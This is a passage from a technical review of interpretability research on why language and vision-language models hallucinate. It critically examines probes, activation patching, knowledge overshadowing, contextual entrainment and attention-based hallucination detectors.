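If the gate margin is negative, the model writes something other than an answer in the expected form, such as a punctuation mark. If the gate margin is positive and the value margin is negative, the model names a wrong candidate. For example, if the correct answer "apple" scores 5, "banana" scores 7 and a comma scores 6, the gate margin is 1 and the value margin is −2, so the model answers "banana".

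With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 11% of the two-key questions correctly, and in 65% of its errors it gave a wrong candidate. In the harder version it answered 4% correctly, and in 82% of its errors it gave a wrong candidate. Gemma-2-2B answered 99.5% correctly in the two-key version and 80% in the harder one.

The kind of error depends heavily on the filler. When the filler was a single repeated token, Qwen failed to name any candidate in 79% of its errors on the two-key task at 256 tokens, and in all of them at 1,024 tokens. Naming a wrong candidate may be the main error only when the filler keeps repeating one.

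In another variant, the prompt has one key with one value, and the filler repeats a different word. At 256 tokens, the right word outscored every other candidate in 91% of trials, but Qwen wrote it in only 24% because a token outside the candidate list usually scored higher.

### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues describe such failures with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $H$ be the model's final vector at the position where it answers, and let $Y$ be the candidate with the highest score. They define

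$$I_{\text{avail}}=I(V;H),\qquad I_{\text{used}}=I(V;Y),\qquad \eta=\frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

The available information is zero if the vector is unrelated to the right word, and $\log 50$, or 3.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if the vector identifies the word with certainty among 50 equally likely ones. The model computes $Y$ from $H$, so $\eta$ can't exceed 1. A low $\eta$ means the vector contains information about the answer that the model's choice does not reflect.

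Mutual information is hard to measure directly. For the used information they turn the error rate $\varepsilon$ among $M$ candidates into a lower limit, known as Fano's inequality:

$$I_{\text{used}}\ge\log M-h(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log(M-1),\qquad h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$$

In one run, the right word was Qwen's top candidate in 25.5% of trials, which means the model used at least 0.45 nats of information about that word. This is a lower limit, so it doesn't show that the model used little information. A model that always answered "banana" for "apple" and "apple" for "banana" would be wrong every time, yet a reader could always work out the right word from its answer. Such swapping seems unlikely here because the filler keeps promoting one unrelated word, but the error rate alone doesn't rule it out.

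To estimate how much information about the right word was available, they trained a linear probe to predict that word from the vector at the answer position. They trained it on half of the 800 trials and tested it on the trials in the other half where the model had chosen a wrong candidate. The table gives the probe's accuracy at three depths in Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's own accuracy | Probe, input vector | Probe, middle layer | Probe, final layer |
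|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

In the first row, the probe recovered the right word in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong. By Fano's formula, that accuracy corresponds to 2.32 nats, about five times the figure for the model's own choices. Karim and colleagues treat the comparison as a rough guide because the probe's figure covers only errors, while the model's covers all trials. The probe also did much worse at 512 tokens, so longer filler seems to reduce both the information available and how much of it the model uses.

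### Could the model have used the fact?

A probe can recover a fact that the model has no means of using. After the final layer, only the output matrix remains, and that step is linear, like the probe, apart from the usual rescaling. The result in the first row therefore shows that a different matrix could have produced the right word from the same vector. But the probe's matrix only has to separate about 50 words in one prompt format, while the model's has to work for the whole vocabulary in any text.

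An earlier layer could have used the fact if it had been present at the answer position, but at the middle layer the probe recovered it there in only 8% of errors. The fact may still have been at another position, such as that of "apple", from which an attention head could later copy it. A probe at the answer position wouldn't detect it there.

It's also unclear what the probe recovered. The prompt assigns two words, and the filler repeats one of them. If the final vector recorded only which words had appeared and how often, a probe could learn to pick the less frequent word and be right most of the time, even if the model had kept no information about which word belonged to which key. A 2% guessing rate is too low a baseline to rule this out.

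Changing only the requested key, from KEY1 to KEY2, would distinguish these explanations. The probe's output should switch from "apple" to "banana" if it detects the requested value, but stay "apple" if it detects the less frequent word. Even if the output switched, it would take an intervention to show that the model could use the fact, such as strengthening the fact's representation in an earlier layer and checking whether the answer changes.

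### What patching and restating show

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to look for the source of the errors. They built about 160 pairs of prompts for each of three models. The two prompts in a pair had the same keys and values, but one had random filler and the other repeated the wrong word. They copied the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how much this restored the right word's lead over the wrong word.

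Copying a late attention layer restored up to 18% of the lead in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. Copying a late feed-forward layer reduced the lead by up to 20%, 10% and 19%, respectively. Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the right answer and late feed-forward layers corrupt it. Some layers don't fit this pattern, such as three consecutive feed-forward layers in Qwen that each restored 5% to 8% of the lead.

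The main pattern also supports a different reading, in which attention is partly at fault. Copying attention's output from the successful run would have changed nothing if attention had delivered the right word equally well in both runs. The gain suggests that late attention contributed less to the right word in the failed run.

The negative results for feed-forward layers are harder to read as evidence against those layers. In Qwen, copying the last feed-forward layer's output from the successful run made the failed run worse. No layer follows it, so its output must have favoured the right word less in the successful run than in the failed one. The layer seems to act like the counterweight components that oppose whatever the rest of the model supports. The result doesn't show that the layer overruled good evidence in the failed run.

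Some heads favour the wrong word. In Gemma, on the version that reassigns one key, switching off one head raised the right word's lead by 0.51 points, and switching off another lowered it by 0.32. The key-value failures therefore seem to come both from weaker delivery of the right word and from heads that actively support the wrong one.

Restating the fact near the question had a much larger effect. Karim and colleagues inserted the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler. On the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. On the harder version, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0% to 76%. Restating didn't help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the harder version at 2,048 tokens. Its accuracy stayed below 1% because it no longer answered in the expected form.

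Qwen can evidently do the task when the fact is close by. But a model that had completely lost "apple" would improve just as much if it were given the word again, so the gain doesn't show that the fact was available before. The probe results stop at 512 tokens, where accuracy had already fallen to 39%.

Restating the fact also repeats the correct word, and this repetition alone might raise the word's score, regardless of what the sentence means. Karim and colleagues designed two controls to test such explanations, one with an irrelevant statement and one that assigns the wrong word, but they report results only for the correct statement.

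The effect was smaller in a test with more natural notes. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the fact raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 43% to 60%. But the model scored 43.5% with no filler, so distance was not the main reason for its errors.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A rival answer can also come from patterns that were frequent in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, study prompts that contain two conditions, $A$ and $B$. Condition $A$ overshadows $B$ if adding $B$ makes almost no difference to the output $y$:

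$$p(y\mid AB)\approx p(y\mid A)$$

When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model Olmo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The word "female" is an evidence token, but the names, unlike the day of the budget meeting, have to come from training.

Overshadowing can also affect questions that can be answered from the input alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box. The model answered that the cat had a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when the prompt listed the contents of the box at length, as in the famous thought experiment with a living cat.

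To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on groups of statements that share most of their wording. In each group, one answer $Y_a$ is common and another is rare. They then compared how often the model gives the common answer to each kind of prompt:

$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid\text{rare prompt})}{p(Y_a\mid\text{common prompt})}$$

If a model gives the common answer to 45% of the rare prompts and 90% of the common ones, $R$ is 50%. In the 2024 experiments, when the ratio of common to rare statements rose from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1, Llama-2-7B's $R$ rose from 45.7% to 70.5% on questions about when an event happened, and from 72.7% to 83.0% on questions containing "not".

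The 2025 paper fitted a law to models trained on random token sequences, changing one factor at a time:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

Here $P$ is the ratio of common to rare statements, $S$ is the model's size, and $L$ is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the two cases. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from one about a famous politician, so $L$ is 7. The other symbols are fitted constants. The law predicts that raising $P$ from 5:1 to 50:1 increases $R$ as much as raising it from 10:1 to 100:1, and that larger models do worse. When the researchers used the fitted law to predict $R$ for models fine-tuned on ordinary language, the average error was 8.0% of the true value.

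The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without bound and $R$ can't rise far above 100%. It also fits some of the earlier results loosely. For Llama-2-7B on questions about time, doubling the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 points and doubling it again added 11.7, whereas the law predicts equal increases.

Overshadowing also depends on how long a model is trained. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through many passes over synthetic data. $R$ often approached 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. At first, common statements accounted for most of the loss, so training concentrated on them. As rare statements made up more of the remaining loss, the models learned those too. Overshadowing began and ended sooner in larger models, so the finding that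 it worsens with size may depend on when training stops.

Huang and colleagues also measured attention to the distinguishing token in the heads that mattered most for telling common prompts from rare ones. Their prompts had five tokens, so a head that attended evenly would give each a weight of 0.2. Heads that gave the distinguishing token more than 0.2 tended to disappear from this group as overshadowing grew, and such heads appeared as it faded. The model does seem to pay too little attention to the evidence here. But it may have learned what the token implied before it began to attend to it. The gradient formula allows this order, because training raises a token's attention score only once its value is useful.

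A decoding method from the 2025 paper shows that overshadowed words can still affect the output. It compares the probabilities from the full prompt $X$ with those from a copy $X'$ in which the overshadowed word is masked, and for words that are plausible under both prompts it ranks answers by

$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

Suppose the model gives LeCun a probability of 0.30 and Fei-Fei Li 0.10 when the prompt includes "female", and 0.32 and 0.02 when that word is masked. The difference in log probability is −0.06 for LeCun and 1.61 for Li, so the method picks Li. If masking the word did not change the probabilities, both differences would be zero and the method could not favor either name.

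On NQ-Swap, a test whose documents contradict what models learned in training, the method raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 8.5% to 26.8%. Where it corrected an answer, the evidence had probably reached the output, but a stronger influence had decided the original answer. In the remaining errors, the model may have missed the evidence, or the evidence may have been too weak for the method to recover.

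### Contextual entrainment

Words elsewhere in the prompt also compete with the right answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that models raise the score of any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect it calls contextual entrainment. In one example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Across GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the probability of such tokens could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, though it started at only 0.00001 to 0.001. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

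Unlike an induction head's copying, the effect doesn't require an earlier phrase to recur. It should also make the answer the evidence supports, "Thursday", more likely, since that word appears in the note too. But if the note puts the staff meeting on Monday, "Monday" also becomes more likely. The effect may partly explain the success of the repeated wrong word in the key-value filler.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to widen the right answer's lead over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, they selected 36 heads to turn off this way. The table gives averages on questions they had not used in the search.

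| Measure | No distracting sentence | Distracting sentence | Distracting sentence, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Score of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the distracting word | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,289.6 |

Switching off the heads removed most of the distracting word's gain, but entrainment wasn't causing errors on these questions. The right answer ranked first in every condition, and even with the distraction its average lead was 7.69, or odds of about 2,000 to 1. Entrainment matters more when the lead is small. For questions about the colour of the inside of a fruit, the average lead under distraction was only 0.97, or odds of 2.6 to 1, and switching off 56 heads raised it to 11.16.

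Removing the 36 heads lowered accuracy by at most about 3% on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. Those tasks don't require finding an answer in a document. In tasks that do, the same heads might raise the score of the right word.

The search selected different heads for different kinds of fact, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads were specific to the task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) revises that conclusion. Zheng and Shi tested 19 kinds of relation with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". For each search, they switched off the top 80 heads and measured how much the right answer's lead grew. They divided this gain by the lead lost to the distraction, so 1 means full recovery.

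Heads found on a mixture of all relations scored 1.46 on average, slightly above the 1.40 for heads found on the tested relation. Scores above 1 mean that switching off the heads did more than cancel the distraction, so the heads probably also affect the choice in other ways. Heads found on the same family of relations, without the 80 shared heads, scored 0.96. Many heads are therefore shared across relations, with some specialization. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the head search to whole sentences that a model repeats from its context.

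In these experiments, the right answer comes from the model's memory, while attention heads use the prompt to promote competing words that don't answer the question. Increasing attention to the prompt as a whole could make this kind of error worse.

### Numbers copied from the prompt

In vision-language models, a false statement by the user can compete with the image. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks a model how many objects each image contains and keeps only the images where the count is correct. The paper then overstates the number in the prompt, for example by asking the model to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three.

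When the image contained two to four objects, the three models tested usually gave the true count, but they repeated the false count in the prompt in about 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, that share approached 80% to 90%. One model described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine. The models were also less confident of larger counts when asked directly, so the visual evidence against the prompt's number may have been weaker.

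The researchers switched off one attention head at a time by replacing its output with its average output, which removes information specific to the current input. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false count to the true one, then switched off the top few together. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads off | False count, normal model | False count, random heads off | False count, selected heads off | True count, normal → selected heads off |
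|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

The largest drop, in Janus-Pro, was 54 percentage points. Accuracy on the plain counting question changed by about a point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision. Switching off the same heads also made the models less likely to repeat a wrong colour that the prompt gave for an object. The share of answers that followed the prompt fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

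The same two heads, both in the first layer, were the strongest in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which share a language model but process images differently. This suggests that the copying comes from the language model and begins before much of the image has been combined with the text.

The models could use the image evidence, because they gave the true count in more than 70% of cases once a few attention heads were turned off. This supports the view that the number in the prompt outweighed the image. But turning off those heads also increased the share of attention going to the image, by 12 percentage points in layer 2 of LLaVA-OneVision and by smaller amounts in later layers of the other models. When active, the heads may have both promoted the false number and reduced later heads' attention to the image.

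### Concepts activated by noise

A rival answer may also arise when the input has little structure for the model to use. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large list:

$$x\approx\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+b$$

Each direction $d_i$ stands for a possible concept, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that concept is. The vector $b$ is the same for every input.

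Researchers gave a vision transformer 1.3 million images of pure noise and trained autoencoders on its internal vectors. They interpreted each resulting direction by finding the ordinary photographs that activated it most. A direction counted as coherent if the labels of its top 16 photographs had an average cosine similarity in meaning of at least 0.75. Many directions passed, and some also passed a stricter test, in which adding the direction to the model's vectors changed the predicted label of all 32 unrelated images to the matching concept.

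The second experiment used autoencoders trained on ordinary images and text. When Suresh and colleagues cut images into small patches and shuffled them, as many as 38 more concepts became active on average. Shuffling the individual words of a text activated up to 81 more in the small language model Pythia-160M. The increases were smaller when larger pieces were left intact, and they were largest in the middle layers.

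Suresh and colleagues interpret the larger number of active concepts on shuffled text as evidence that the model applies familiar, input-insensitive concepts to material that lacks them. But an autoencoder trained on normal text may need more directions to approximate the unusual vectors that shuffled text produces, even if the model doesn't represent more meaning. The increase is also a response to the change in input. Testing whether a concept is insensitive to input would require editing the evidence for that concept.

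They then tested whether active concepts predict hallucination. Gemma 2B-IT summarized 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully hallucinated). A linear method predicted each summary's score from the concepts that the source article activated. At layer 11, the best of those tested, it explained 27% of the variation in scores for articles it hadn't seen. It also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median, and was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

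These predictions use only activity from before the model writes its summary, so the predicted errors are at least partly tied to how the model processes the article. The concepts may still reflect an article's topic or difficulty without causing the errors. To test whether they cause errors, Suresh and colleagues suppressed the ten most predictive of the 16,384 concepts while the model read the article. Among the 252 summaries with the highest scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

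Because the researchers chose the worst summaries, almost any change that produced new ones might have lowered the average somewhat. The fair comparison is with suppressing ten random concepts. Even a clear difference would not show whether attention had missed facts in the article or the suppressed concepts had outweighed them. An answer-changing edit to a fact in the article could help tell these apart too. If the edit altered the model's internal vectors at the point where it writes that part of the summary, but the summary kept the old claim, then the edit had reached the model and something else had determined the wording.

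## What attention patterns show in hallucinated text

Most of the experiments so far changed the model or its input. A simpler approach is to change neither, record the attention weights while the model writes, and compare the weights for hallucinated and correct parts of its output. Researchers usually report how well a measure separates the two groups as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A value below 0.5 means that hallucinated outputs tend to score lower than correct ones.

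### Translations detached from their source

This work began with machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found translations "completely untethered from the source material" and described a way to provoke them. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later distinguished hallucinations under perturbation, where a small change to the source text drastically changes the translation, from natural hallucinations, which occur with an unaltered source.

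In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), a model correctly translated two English sentences about Republicans abroad and convention delegates into Chinese. When the same sentences contained a few misspellings, such as "runing" for "running", the model instead produced a notice that administrators may delete comments.

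Misspellings shouldn't change a translation, so the model was too sensitive to the edit, not insensitive in the sense defined here. To find out whether the notice still depended on the source, one would have to edit the misspelled text again, this time changing its meaning.

Researchers based their early explanation of hallucination on attention patterns. In hallucinated translations, nearly all the attention weight fell on the end-of-sentence token and punctuation, which have little content. They concluded that the model had stopped using the source and was only continuing its own text.

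Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, examined this with a measure that doesn't rely on attention weights alone. Layerwise relevance propagation starts from the score of the predicted token and divides it among the parts of the model that produced it, layer by layer, back to the input. The shares always add up to the same total. At step $t$, the contributions $R_t$ of the source tokens $x_i$ and the already translated tokens $y_j$ therefore satisfy

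$$\sum_i R_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j)=1$$

Replacing the start of a translation with the start of an unrelated sentence sharply reduced the source's share, even when the false start was only one token long. But in ordinary translation, the end-of-sentence token contributed more than any other source token, so heavy reliance on it is not by itself a sign of hallucination.

Xu and colleagues tested hallucinations that the model produced on its own, without a forced false start. They altered 50,000 English sentences with misspellings, stray capitals or an inserted token, and kept 2,200 cases in which the original translation was sound and the new one had almost nothing in common with it. The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinated translations, by about 0.1. The end-of-sentence token supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinated translations and 11.2% in the originals.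 Guerreiro and colleagues had also found in 2022 that attention to this token didn't indicate hallucination.

In hallucinated translations, the source contributions came from a few tokens, mostly near the beginning, and hardly changed from one output word to the next. Normally, they shift through the source as the translation progresses. The source clearly affected the hallucinated words, but a large source contribution doesn't mean that the source made the correct words more likely.

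Attention weights gave a less consistent picture. The table shows how far hallucinated translations differed from the originals, in standard deviations.

| What changed | Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of source tokens with a high contribution | Attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Proportion of source tokens with a high contribution | Relevance | −1.05 | −1.13 |
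| Similarity of the pattern from word to word | Attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |
| Similarity of the pattern from word to word | Relevance | +3.16 | +2.16 |

For fluent hallucinations, which are the more misleading kind, attention and relevance differ in sign. Xu and colleagues built two small detectors with the same features, one using attention and the other using relevance, and tested them on natural translations labelled by bilingual annotators. The relevance detector reached an AUROC of 0.914 for German to English and 0.965 for English to Chinese, compared with 0.701 and 0.686 for the attention detector. However, the attention detector averaged the weights over all heads, which may have hidden differences between heads.

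Hallucinations made up 45% and 27% of those test sets, far more than in normal use. On 10,000 ordinary news sentences, nine of the relevance detector's 20 strongest alarms were real hallucinations.

### Attention to the supplied text

A chatbot reads the prompt and its own answer as one sequence, so each head divides its attention between them. The detector Lookback Lens (Chuang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two parts. If $\bar a_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average weight per prompt token and $\bar a_{\text{answer}}$ the average weight per token of the answer so far, a head's ratio is

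$$r=\frac{\bar a_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar a_{\text{prompt}}+\bar a_{\text{answer}}}$$

A simple classifier then combines the ratios of all heads.

A single ratio can be misleading. Suppose the prompt with the budget note has 50 tokens and the answer so far has five. One head puts 0.98 of its weight on the first token of the prompt, 0.01 on the rest of the prompt and 0.01 on the answer. Its ratio is 0.91, although it takes almost nothing from the note. Another head puts 0.40 on "Thursday" and 0.60 on the answer, and its ratio is only 0.06. The classifier can learn that a high ratio is a good sign in one head and a bad one in another, but the ratio doesn't show how much of the note a head uses.

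ReDeEP (Sun and colleagues, 2024) scores how much a model's copying heads take from the supplied documents and how much its feed-forward layers add from what the model learned in training. According to the paper, the model hallucinates when the heads contribute too little and the feed-forward layers too much.

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) tested ReDeEP on five models and six datasets in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*. It did poorly, with AUROC ranging from 0.37 to 0.73. In several cases AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that ReDeEP tended to rate hallucinated answers as better grounded than correct ones. ReDeEP was a rival to their own detector, and it might have done better with different settings. But the reversal between datasets is a problem for any account based on a fixed imbalance between two routes.

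### Copying heads that find no match

Bazarova and colleagues' own detector, TOHA, treats tokens as points and each head's attention weights as links between them, where a link's length is 1 minus its weight. It finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, then divides that total by the number of answer tokens. An answer token with an attention weight of 0.9 on "Thursday" in the note adds 0.1 to the total, while one whose strongest available link has a weight of 0.3 adds 0.7.

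TOHA averages this score over at most ten heads, chosen using a small set of labelled answers. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7B. Some of the other methods in the comparison work by comparing several sampled answers. Bazarova and colleagues limited these methods to between one and five samples to keep the amount of computation comparable.

| Task | TOHA | Best of eight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers from web passages (MS MARCO) | 0.76 | 0.68 |
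| News summaries (CNN/DM and recent news) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Very short summaries (XSum) | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Many of the most useful heads were among the 25 heads in the model that copied tokens most strongly, and they often attended strongly to the first token in hallucinated answers. Four copying heads chosen without labelled answers still scored 0.89 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B, but only 0.62 on MS MARCO.

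This agrees with what Wu and colleagues saw in retrieval heads, and it is ambiguous for the same reason. The missing match could cause the error or result from it, and TOHA would give a high score in either case.

The score also depends on how strong a link is, not on which prompt token it reaches. If the first token counts as part of the prompt, a weight of 0.6 on it gives the same distance as a weight of 0.6 on "Thursday". Hallucinated answers must therefore score higher because their links are weaker overall, not because they link to the first token.

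### Two measures that leave out the target

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested whether different kinds of hallucination need different detectors. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, worked best when the model made up a fact instead of recalling it or declining to answer. It did poorly when the model misused the input, because the wrong answers were consistent across samples. Measures that average attention over the input worked best for those errors. For Qwen2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 and averaged attention had an AUROC of 0.722.

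This seems to show that models attend less to the input when they misuse it, but the formula makes that unlikely. The method gives each answer token a confidence

$$c_t=\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)\,\bar a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability, $\bar a_t$ is the average weight that a head gives each input token, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A head's weights add up to 1, so over 500 input tokens the average can't exceed 0.002. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $p_t=0.9$, attention then changes the confidence by less than 1%.

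A second version averages attention over all earlier tokens, including the answer so far. That average is also close to zero on a long input and barely depends on where the attention goes. This version scored 0.722 too, so where the model attended can't explain the result. Ordinary token probability scored only 0.504, so something else in the formula must help. That could be the length of the answer, because each token after the first adds a nearly constant penalty. Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to maximize AUROC on the benchmarks they tested.

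van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a head's attention is from an even spread over $T$ tokens:

$$D=\log T-H(a),\qquad H(a)=-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$$

With 100 tokens, $D$ is zero when attention is spread evenly and 4.6 when one token has all the weight. A classifier trained on the $D$ values from every head predicted whether answers were correct in three small models. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, about 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K.

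These are good scores, but a head that attends only to the first token has the same $D$ as one that attends only to "Thursday". The TriviaQA and TruthfulQA questions came without a supporting document, so the signal there can't come from the model ignoring evidence in a document. On TriviaQA, attention within the prompt, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer tokens. Some of the signal probably reflects how hard or unfamiliar the question is.

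The signal doesn't come from a few faulty heads either. When van Dijk dropped the 50 most informative heads from the classifier's input, AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. No head was selected on all four datasets. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the method scored 0.78 and TOHA scored 0.71, but van Dijk took TOHA's figure from the earlier paper, which used an older version of the model.

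### Fading and persisting image attention

Many attempts to reduce hallucination in vision-language models assume that the model attends too little to the image. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this, but *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found cases where the model made errors despite high attention to the image.

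| Study | What it examined | Image attention in hallucinated output |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Objects named in long image descriptions | Low, and mostly late in the description |
| Hu and colleagues | The text leading up to real and invented objects | Lower in early layers, higher in middle and deep layers |
| Cao and colleagues | Wrong answers to questions about images | Often high as the wrong answer emerged |

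Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the image fell steadily as models wrote descriptions. Hallucinated words clustered late in the descriptions and were much more common among the 30% of words with the least image attention. But image attention tends to fall in any long answer, because the growing text takes up some of the same total weight. Models may also name the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones later. Together, these trends would put hallucinations where image attention is low, even if low attention didn't cause them. A fairer test would compare image attention for real and hallucinated objects at the same point in a description.

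Their other finding, that attention spreads more widely over the image for hallucinated words, has a similar problem. Attention concentrated on the computer when the model named one that was in the picture, but scattered when it named a potted plant that wasn't there, as we would expect when no part of the image matches the word.

Hu and colleagues looked at the words before each object, which avoids part of this problem. They also excluded real objects named after the first hallucinated one, since that error could have affected everything that followed. Just before an invented object, the models attended less to the prompt and to their own earlier text, and their attention was more diffuse. This doesn't fit the idea that the model shifts attention from the image to its own words. The higher image attention in the middle layers might reflect an unsuccessful search of the image.

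Cao and colleagues describe a case in which LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The right answer was no, but the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.58. Attention to the image stayed high while "Yes" overtook "No" in the middle layers, and it peaked at the layer where the model was most confident of the wrong answer.

They also read off the answer that each layer favoured in a set of hallucinated cases. The layer with the most image attention favoured the right answer in only 7.7% of them. A low figure is partly expected, because all these cases ended in a wrong answer and layers near the end usually agree with the output. The result shows that a model can attend strongly to an image and still get the answer wrong, but without the same figure for correct answers, it doesn't show that high image attention is a warning sign.

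Total image attention is a crude measure because it counts inert background tokens as well as the object in question, and it hides differences between heads. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how each head split its attention among the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the image, the user's text and the model's own text. It defined a head's usual role as its average split on correct words, then measured how far the head departed from that role on hallucinated words.

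Heads in the same model often deviated from their usual attention in opposite directions. The overall link between image attention and hallucination also reversed between yes-or-no questions and free descriptions. Wang and colleagues grouped LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated words by how attention deviated from usual. One group had unusually high image attention, another had unusually low image attention, and the third had unusually high attention to the model's own text. Other studies may therefore report conflicting averages because they covered different mixtures of errors, as well as different layers and tasks.

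A linear classifier trained on these departures had an average AUROC of 0.932 across six models and four benchmarks. It did better on yes-or-no questions (0.970) than on descriptions (0.895). But for the yes-or-no questions, the researchers supplied answers instead of always letting the model choose, and counted the wrong ones as hallucinations. The model might have answered correctly on its own, so part of the score may reflect how it processes an answer it would not have generated.

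The classifier did detect some of the models' own errors. Reversing the flagged answers raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 2.8 points on one benchmark and 7.0 on another. Reversing an answer doesn't change the attention that came with it, so the gain doesn't show whether that attention caused the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the departures could cause hallucination, result from it or be an attempt to correct it.

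### Why a weight does not measure use

A head's contribution depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights, so a no-op sink can receive most of the attention and add almost nothing. Later layers can also cancel or outweigh a large contribution.

A weight on a position also isn't a weight on the word that was originally there. By the later layers, each position holds information from many others. As Hajji and colleagues note, Abnar and Zuidema found in 2020 that attention weights in deep layers tend to even out and correlate only weakly with other measures of importance. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which follows attention through the layers. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, then

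$$R^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\left(A^{(\ell)}+I\right)R^{(\ell-1)}$$

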